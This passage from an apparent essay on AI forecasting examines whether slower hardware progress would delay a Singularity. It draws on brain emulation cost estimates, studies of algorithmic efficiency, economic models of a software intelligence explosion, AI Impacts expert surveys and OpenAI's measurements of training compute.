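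The economist Robin Hanson discussed an earlier version of the model in *Computing cost floor soon*. He accepted that progress might slow, but found it "crazy implausible" that costs would soon stop falling for good while computers were still far more expensive than brains. He also objected that the model's budget never grows, as if economic growth would stop too. The steady exponential has no cost floor and still gives a late date, so the floor isn't the only reason for pessimism. Hanson's objection to the fixed budget is harder to answer, because a limit of $1 billion already looks low next to what AI companies spend on computing in a year.

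The model may also be too optimistic, because it includes only three requirements. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts of emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it needs, and that slow progress in any of the others could hold it back. For example, the model does not count the cost of energy. When Sandberg combined his results with trends in the energy efficiency of computers, most emulations used far more power than a biological brain, and some used more than the world's electricity production.

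### Hardware and scanning in 2025 and 2026

Computing hardware is cheaper than the roadmap's cautious trend predicted, at least on paper. That trend implies that $1 million buys about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2026. At the price Epoch AI gives for Google's TPU v6e, $1 million buys about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a hundred times as many. At that price, chips for level 4 would cost about $4 million, for level 5 about $44 billion, and for level 6 about $44 trillion.

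These prices assume that the chips run at peak speed, which an emulation would probably not achieve. AI chips are built for multiplying large matrices, while simulated neurons constantly exchange small signals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware bottlenecks for a mammalian brain are now memory capacity and the speed of the connections between processors. The roadmap had expected $1 million to buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 by 2019, and processing to be the harder problem. But it also warned that memory capacity was growing much faster than access speed, which had improved only tenfold in about 19 years.

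The largest simulations show how much the hardware needed depends on the level of detail. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes an earlier model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, about a twentieth of the roadmap's figure. Another team simulated a mouse cortex in much greater biological detail and needed 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku for only 9 million neurons. Neither model is an emulation, because neither reproduces a particular brain from a complete scan.

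Researchers also have to adjust a model's settings until it behaves like the original, which can take many runs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls detailed spiking models poorly suited to repeated fitting, even where a single run is feasible. Cheaper hardware would therefore still help.

Scanning has improved, but it is still far from being able to map a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 in the original project on the worm *C. elegans*, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would make the total about $86 billion.

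That projection holds only if checking the software's tracing of neurons becomes much cheaper. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Having people correct the tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. Better image-recognition software could reduce the cost of correction, so progress in AI may now do more for emulation than cheaper chips would.

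A map of the connections also doesn't show how each neuron behaves. No method can yet record every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The 2025 summary concludes that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

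Hardware could become the main barrier again, depending on how much detail an emulation needs, which researchers still haven't settled. If level 4 is enough, the processors are already affordable and a further slowdown would matter little. If emulation requires level 6, computation must become hundreds of times cheaper before even the largest technology companies could afford it. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting complete data on worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies to test which biological details an emulation can leave out.

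## The argument that software, not hardware, sets the date

AI researchers who aren't trying to emulate a brain have more freedom to look for methods that need less computing power, but in 2010 nobody knew a method that would produce human-level AI on any computer. If this was the main obstacle, the date of a Singularity depended on when someone found such a method, and slower hardware progress might not delay it. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg concluded that, in this case, hardware could still determine how abrupt the Singularity would be.

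### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg traced the hardware argument to Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. The latest semiconductor industry roadmap had amazed Sandberg with its optimism, but he and Shulman questioned whether human-level AI would soon follow cheap processors.

They first looked at how much past hardware gains had improved AI. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's summary of their talk, the link was weak in many areas but not absent. Faster machines had allowed some impressive improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. The spread of computers had also drawn clever people into computer science. But better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine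 intelligence had not improved as radically.

That last comparison is weakened by its dependence on how one measures intelligence. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, charts the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed number of points, a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings, adds only 30 times that number. Progress can therefore look modest even when every gain depends on faster hardware.

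Shulman and Sandberg attributed the weak link between hardware and AI progress to what they called serial bottlenecks. AI needs new algorithms, which depend on rare insights. Adding researchers does not bring those insights proportionally sooner, since 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten. Researchers also have to see the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If this is right, progress should be slow, irregular and hard to predict, however fast computers improve.

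The final step in the argument concerns hardware overhang, the spare computing power available when the first human-level AI arrives. The longer the software takes, the larger the overhang, so the Singularity should be gradual if it comes early and abrupt if it comes late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a Singularity that was both late and gradual.

He considered the abrupt version more dangerous, because society would have little warning and the developers would have little time to make the AI docile. The developers would also be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals.

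### What slower hardware does to each kind of Singularity

To see the effect of a slowdown, suppose that in 2010 the largest AI project can afford about a thousandth of the computing power that a human-level AI needs, a gap of ten doublings. Suppose also that the project's budget and the computing power the AI needs both stay the same.

| Time for price-performance to double | Project can afford one AI | If the software is ready in 2020 | If the software is ready in 2050 |
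|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2030 | One copy in 2030 | About 1,000 copies in 2050 |
| 3 years | 2040 | One copy in 2040 | About 10 copies in 2050 |
| 4 years | 2050 | One copy in 2050 | One copy in 2050 |
| 5 years | 2060 | One copy in 2060 | One copy in 2060 |

If the software is ready early, a hardware slowdown delays the AI by as long as it delays the hardware. It also slows what follows, because the number of copies of the AI doubles every four or five years instead of every two. If the software takes until 2050, moderately slower hardware does not change the date, but it removes the overhang of spare hardware. Hardware becomes the limit again only if doublings take more than four years.

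The bottom rows describe a Singularity that is both late and gradual, a combination Sandberg had considered difficult to defend. He assumed that hardware would keep improving while researchers looked for the software. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution against a large overhang, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

Machine learning complicates this argument because training a system takes far more computation than running it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that the computers used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Developers with barely enough computing power to train an AI would therefore still have a large overhang once it was trained. The advantage shrinks if the AI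 thinks slowly. If it takes thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

### Who still needed faster hardware

Sandberg counted Chalmers among the critics of the inference from cheap hardware to AI. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers called software the biggest bottleneck and hardware trends a poor guide to when AI will arrive. His case for an intelligence explosion allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive, so it could still hold despite a long slowdown in hardware progress. It still requires computers to eventually become powerful enough to run the AI. A speed explosion depends much more on hardware, which has to keep improving throughout.

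Muehlhauser and Salamon also declined to assume that hardware trends determine progress in software, or that a faster computer thinks faster. A break in Moore's law therefore does not refute their claim that AI will probably arrive, though it weakens one reason for expecting rapid change afterwards. In an earlier abstract, Salamon (2011) pointed out that software, unlike a biological brain, can move to faster machines. She wrote that if AI was limited by software, there might already be enough hardware to run it far above human speed once someone had designed it. That requires hardware to have passed the level the AI needs by then, through past progress or further growth.

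Yudkowsky based his 1996 argument on repeated doublings of computer speed, but he later called himself agnostic about how long Moore's law would last. Hardware still mattered to the dates he expected. In 2013, when he listed for Shulman the setbacks that could explain a very late arrival of AI, he included a near-complete halt in Moore's law.

These forecasters could all accept slower hardware progress without giving up the Singularity, but their arguments fail if hardware permanently stops short of what the best possible software needs. The more that better methods can reduce the computation required, the less likely this is.

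### How fast algorithms have improved

In 2013, Katja Grace compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in six domains, including chess and Go, physics simulations, and programs for solving logic and scheduling problems. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote her finding that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, and that improvements were mostly small and fairly steady.

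The estimates required a lot of judgement. For chess and Go, Grace used published results to work out how much a doubling of computing power improved play, and credited software with any improvement that Moore's law did not explain. She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract attention and problems with good measures may improve faster.

If the same proportions held for AI as a whole, hardware would account for between half and two thirds of progress. Halving the pace of hardware progress would slow overall progress by a quarter to a third, and stopping it would slow overall progress by half to two thirds, provided algorithms kept improving as fast as before.

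Mixed integer programming, which covers many planning and scheduling problems, offers a cleaner test because researchers can run old and new versions of commercial software on the same computer. On a benchmark of 1,892 problems, the software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. This made it several hundred thousand times faster, compared with a gain of about 1,500 times from Moore's law. The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark, so he had a reason to want large gains. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where measured progress was greater.

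Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, applied a similar test to neural networks. They started with AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in the field. Their version put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and stopped counting as soon as each one matched AlexNet. The cost of training was

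operations per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes.

EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, could be trained to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less computation. It needed 22 times fewer passes over the training data and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over that period.

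The factor of 44 depends on choices in the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and counting only those passes would reduce the factor to 30. A smoother schedule for adjusting how fast the networks learned often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Progress also varied by task. In translation, the computation needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years.

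Hernandez and Brown thought their method understated progress, because it measures only reductions in the computing power needed to do what AI could already do. It leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. This also limits its use for dating a Singularity, which requires abilities that no system has yet. A forecaster cannot predict when someone will find the method for those abilities from a trend in the computing power needed to train image recognition. Ajeya Cotra still used the result as an input to her 2020 forecast.

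Later studies focus on language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Some cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while others include later training and everything else that improves the result. The last column converts each rate by arithmetic.

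| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 17 years |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years |
| Pretraining, language models up to 2023 | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| All methods, estimate from 2025 | 3.5-fold | 5.5 years |
| All methods, estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 3 years |

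The price-performance of AI chips grows 49% a year, so it takes about 17 years to improve a thousandfold. Hardware therefore improves as fast as algorithms only if the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The estimates vary so much that forecasters can get very different dates from the same hardware trend. The range is hard to narrow because AI companies have published little since 2024 about how much computation they used to train their models.

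### Better algorithms also need computing power

These rates of progress might not continue if computing power stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern network with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

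They found a likely explanation when they compared networks of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over an older design, the LSTM, when the performance target was harder. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest target and 29-fold at a harder one, and they estimated it at about 77-fold for the amounts of computation typical of 2017.

Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed 3.7-fold. Together these make about 1,300-fold, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both changes produce larger gains with more computation. In their account, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale.

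The extrapolation to larger models is the weak point, because the largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (the values a network adjusts as it learns), far fewer than the leading models of 2023. If the result holds, though, a slowdown in computing power would leave developers with less computation and also reduce how much of it the methods they already know can save.

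Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. If T stays at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Any improvement in A beyond 100 has no effect until T grows. Better algorithms would then be able to make up for stalled hardware only up to a point.

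They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. The historical record cannot settle the matter, because computing power grew throughout.

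Developers also need computing power to find new algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computation in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. This is good evidence that experiments are valuable, but not that progress would stop without more of them, since a company with plenty of chips has little reason to use them sparingly.

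### An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware

In 2025 this question became central to a dispute about whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. The scenario starts when AI can do all the work of AI research and assumes that the amount of hardware stays constant from then on, which is a harsher limit than any slowdown so far. If an explosion can happen under that limit, slower hardware progress cannot rule it out.

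Forethought explains the main condition with an invented example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs. What happens next depends on how quickly further progress gets harder:

- If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down.
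- If each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and on paper the series reaches infinity after eight months.

The boundary lies at twice as many papers per doubling. Forethought expresses this through a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Each doubling then takes

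2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and if r is 0.5, it takes twice as long.

For image recognition, an Epoch AI analysis put r at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because improvements in training combine with other gains, such as better ways of using a finished model. These figures come from years when hardware was growing, so Forethought cut its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Progress would fizzle out at the lower end of that range and lead to an explosion at the upper end, so the effect of computing power on research could decide the outcome.

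Forethought gave several reasons why a shortage of computing power might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers might design better experiments, catch mistakes before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on improvements that need no large training run.

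These replies are plausible, but Forethought chose the size of its reduction by judgement. It also acknowledged that each increase in hardware may have allowed researchers to make easy discoveries, which would run out if hardware stopped growing. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

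Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the effect from data. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms so far, K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, human or artificial. F combines K and L into research effort, and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones, and λ describes how much extra effort adds to progress when people work in parallel.

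The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. In the middle row of the table, γ is the weight of computing power in research.

| Value of σ | What it means | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour can replace computing power | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour can partly replace it | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
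| Below 1 | Research needs both | φ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which means that when computing power halves in price relative to labour, companies use about six times as much of it per employee.

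But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and these became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a company could afford, instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data support opposite conclusions depending on whether researchers need experiments this large.

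The data are also thin. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the salaries come from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. That assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing power. A different method lowered it to 0.89, just below the value that separates the two cases.

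The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of the scenario, leaves bottlenecks in computing power to future research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The loop sustains an acceleration without more hardware or more human researchers if

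return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 index points, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive while the index rose 16 points. That is 9% per point, so the loop has about 60% of the required strength.

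Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. If so, the loop is even weaker, although they expect the loop to strengthen as AI improves. The estimated return to research may also be too high for fixed hardware, because it comes from years when training runs were growing.

One experiment they cite, by the AI evaluation group METR, suggests that present systems quickly run out of good ideas. An AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and METR counted the cost of running both the agent and its experiments. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept bringing gains. The agent's results come from a single run on one task. A shortage of insight, which Shulman and Sandberg suspected, explains them better than a shortage of chips, because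 the agent stopped making progress even as METR paid for more computation.

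## What AI researchers said half the hardware progress would have cost

Studies of algorithms can't show how much AI would have improved in a decade with slower hardware progress, because hardware didn't progress more slowly. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to estimate it. The median answer was that AI would have made half as much progress if hardware prices had fallen only about half as far. The same survey asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and the date researchers predicted moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

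### Five questions about the past decade

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each person received a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about 12 minutes. The paper lists questions on the inputs to AI research but not the answers, which appear in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

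In the hardware question, respondents read that over the last ten years "the cost of computing hardware has fallen by a factor of 20". They then had to imagine that it had fallen "by only a factor of 5 over that time", or "around half as far on a log scale". They answered the question "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" with a percentage.

On a log scale, each halving of the price is an equal step. A 20-fold fall in price is about 4.3 halvings, and a fivefold fall is about 2.3, or 54% as many. By the end of the imagined decade, a dollar would have bought a quarter as much computation as it really did.

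Four similar questions covered researcher effort, training data, funding and algorithms, and each respondent in this part of the survey got three of the five questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts repeated all five in later rounds. The 2022 medians come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the 2023 ranking comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

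| What respondents had to imagine | Answers, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 | Size of the loss, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall fivefold instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% | 60% | Largest |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% | 50% | Among the two smallest |
| Half as much effort on training data | 71 | 40% | 50% | In between |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% | 35% | In between |
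| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% | Among the two smallest |

AI Impacts published the spread of the 2016 answers only as histograms, without quartiles. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a wide range of views about every input. They also thought the losses were similar enough across the five inputs to count against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress.

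### Why the losses add up to more than everything

The five answers are not shares of AI progress, so the median answer does not mean that hardware caused half of it. If each input contributed a separate share, halving an input would remove half of its share. A 50% loss would then mean that hardware had contributed about 100% of progress, and that algorithms had too. The five shares from 2016 would add up to about 420%.

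The answers make more sense if the inputs to AI progress multiply, as the factors of effective compute do. Slower hardware progress could then reduce total progress by half even if algorithms were just as important, and faster algorithmic progress could make up for the loss.

The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for researchers, data and computers, so a laboratory with half the budget has less of all three. Cheap hardware also helps researchers find better algorithms. A respondent who accounted for these effects would have counted some losses under more than one input.

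Hardware ranked first partly because the survey described such a large cut. With half the funding, a laboratory can buy half as much computation, but in the hardware question, the same budget buys only a quarter as much by the end of the decade. A fairer comparison would have asked about hardware costs falling tenfold instead of 20-fold, and the median loss would probably have been smaller.

Even so, the answers are evidence against two extreme positions. The median loss from slower hardware would have been close to zero if the typical respondent had thought software alone set the pace, and close to 100% if they had thought AI could not advance without the full hardware trend.

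### What the median answer would do to a forecast

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061. Suppose hardware prices had then begun to fall half as fast, and AI had progressed at half speed as a result. The following dates are arithmetic, not forecasts from the survey:

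- Hardware slows permanently: 45 ÷ 0.5 = 90 years, or 2106
- Hardware slows for ten years and then recovers: 45 + 5 = 50 years, or 2066

The second delay is only five years because ten years at half speed still produce five years' worth of progress. With the 2022 answers, a 60% loss leaves AI progressing at 40% of its normal speed, so the 37 years that respondents expected would become about 92, and the date would be around 2114.

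The permanent case may overstate the delay, because respondents had presumably already allowed for the hardware progress they expected. Someone who believed Moore's law was ending would have given a later date, so doubling their wait counts the slowdown twice. The permanent case could also understate the delay if researchers run out of easy improvements in algorithms and come to depend more on hardware.

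The survey asked only about a slowdown, so these answers don't cover hardware that stops improving altogether. Extending the median answer in a straight line to that case would imply that AI progress stops too, which contradicts the gains researchers have measured from better software on unchanged computers.

The years after 2016 did not test the median answer either. At Epoch AI's long-run rate for AI chips, 32% a year, performance per dollar rises about 16-fold in a decade, which is much closer to the question's 20-fold improvement than to its fivefold one.

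### How reliable the answers are

Respondents had to judge a decade that most of them had only partly experienced as researchers, since their median career length in 2016 was six years. Their answers also depended on what they thought would have happened to neural networks, which became competitive during that decade with the help of graphics chips. A respondent who thought neural networks would have failed without cheap chips could reasonably have answered 90%, while one who expected researchers to find methods that needed less computation might have answered 20%.

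The 20-fold figure may have been wrong. AI Impacts' own 2017 estimate for graphics chips implies about a sevenfold improvement in ten years, while Epoch AI's later data imply about 17-fold. If the lower estimate is right, hardware actually improved about as slowly as respondents were asked to imagine.

The samples were small. The five questions received 333 answers in 2016, which is 111 people if everyone answered three. With 64 answers on hardware, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 24th to the 41st answer when the answers are ranked by size. All five medians were multiples of ten, which suggests people gave round numbers, so a few different answers could have moved a median by ten points. The difference between hardware and funding in 2016 may therefore be chance. Hardware came first in both later rounds, which is better evidence, although the size of the imagined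 cut still favours it.

Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% to the hardware question means AI would have made no progress in a period when computing still became five times cheaper, which few researchers can have believed.

The wording also gave respondents numbers to start from. In the hardware question, 75 was the example answer for someone who thought progress was proportional to computation per dollar, and 20 was another example. The median answer was 50, about halfway between them. The examples cannot fully explain that median, because the algorithms question included only the 20 and also had a median of 50. From 2022 the hardware question referred to "the last n years" instead of ten, so its later medians may cover a different period from the others.

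Nobody tested how much the wording of the input questions affected the answers, but wording made a large difference elsewhere in the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 40 years away. Respondents who were asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Those who were asked first about particular jobs, and then about the automation of all jobs, said a 50% chance was 90 years away.

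### How the expected date moved

Each respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. To get the headline dates, the survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. In the 2025 journal version of the paper on the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give comparable dates for the first three surveys.

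AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The dates given for it here come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
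| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

A separate survey from late 2019 is consistent with the early part of this record, when forecasts changed little. Respondents in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, though the survey's definition also included machines that could do almost every task.

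The two columns of dates are decades apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey team could not explain the gap, which makes any single date hard to take literally. The change over time is more trustworthy, because respondents answered nearly the same questions in each round. In 2023, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, twice as far as those who were given probabilities and asked for years. Even 34 years was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

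Cheaper hardware probably does not explain the 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023, because by Epoch AI's figures the performance per dollar of AI chips rose very slowly in 2023. The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Grace and colleagues describe the preceding year as eventful for AI. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that respondents were reacting to what the new systems could do.

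The published answers do not show that anyone changed a forecast date because of hardware. In 2016, respondents could explain why they disagreed with the typical researcher about timing, and what they thought people worried about AI had misunderstood. AI Impacts sorted 74 replies about misunderstandings into categories such as overestimating the state of the art and being influenced by fiction, and none of the specific categories concerned hardware. This is weak evidence, because the question was about fears of AI, not dates, and some replies went into a general "other" category.

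High-level machine intelligence is also different from a Singularity. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence arriving, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, but they did not become more confident that an abrupt acceleration would follow.

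The respondents to these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Only about 10% of the people invited to the latest round replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team also thought it had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals it sampled from. Those researchers have the most experience with very large amounts of computing power, so having too few of them matters especially for the hardware question.

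Expected dates have shifted by about as many years as the slowdown that respondents had to imagine would add. In December 2024, their combined forecast was that high-level machine intelligence was 18 years away. If AI progressed at half speed from then on, high-level machine intelligence would take 36 years and arrive in 2060, a year earlier than researchers had expected in 2016 without any slowdown.

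## OpenAI's 2018 finding that spending had overtaken chip progress

The researchers surveyed in 2016 had to guess how much less AI would have advanced if hardware had improved more slowly. In 2018 OpenAI measured how much computation developers had used to train their largest systems. The amount had grown far faster than chips had improved, mainly because developers were paying to run many more chips at once. How long this growth could last therefore depended more on budgets than on chip prices.

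### How OpenAI estimated training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the finding in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of computation for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate how much. Their chart names 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind. They measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

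Where a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they worked from the hardware:

number of chips × peak speed of each × days of training × share of peak speed reached

Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed that graphics chips ran at a third of their peak speed. On that assumption, AlexNet's five to six days of training on two chips took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days of computation. Counting its operations gives 0.0054. They aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is enough to measure a rise of several orders of magnitude.

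OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The first version of its post, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and estimated that Moore's law, with a doubling time of 18 months, would have produced a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later corrected the first figure and assumed a two-year doubling time for Moore's law, which reduces the 12-fold increase to sevenfold. The corrections make the contrast with Moore's law look larger but do not affect the main result.

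An addendum extended the data back to 1959. Until 2012, training compute for the largest projects had doubled about every two years. That roughly matched the pace of chip improvement under Moore's law, so the cost of these projects had stayed about the same. The older estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten.

Because the trend describes only record-setting projects, forecasters relying on it could miss important research, which often needed much less computing. OpenAI estimated that training the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in 2017, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used that year.

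### Splitting the 300,000-fold rise

OpenAI did not calculate how much of the rise came from cheaper computation, but a rough split is possible. At the pace Grace reported in 2017, a tenfold gain in price-performance every 12 years, six years bring a gain of

10^(6/12) ≈ 3.2.

If cheaper computation accounts for a factor of 3.2 in the 300,000-fold increase, the remaining factor of about 95,000 must have come from more chips, longer runs and specialised hardware. Even at the older pace of tenfold every four years, cheaper computation would explain a factor of about 32, leaving a factor of more than 9,000.

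Extra spending explains only part of the remainder, because specialised chips also deliver more operations per dollar. But OpenAI attributed the rise mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Its figures for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, illustrate this. The ratios are calculated from those figures.

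| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 800 | 400 |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1 |
| Peak speed per chip (10¹² operations per second) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Total (petaflop/s-days) | 0.0058 | 31 | About 5,400 |

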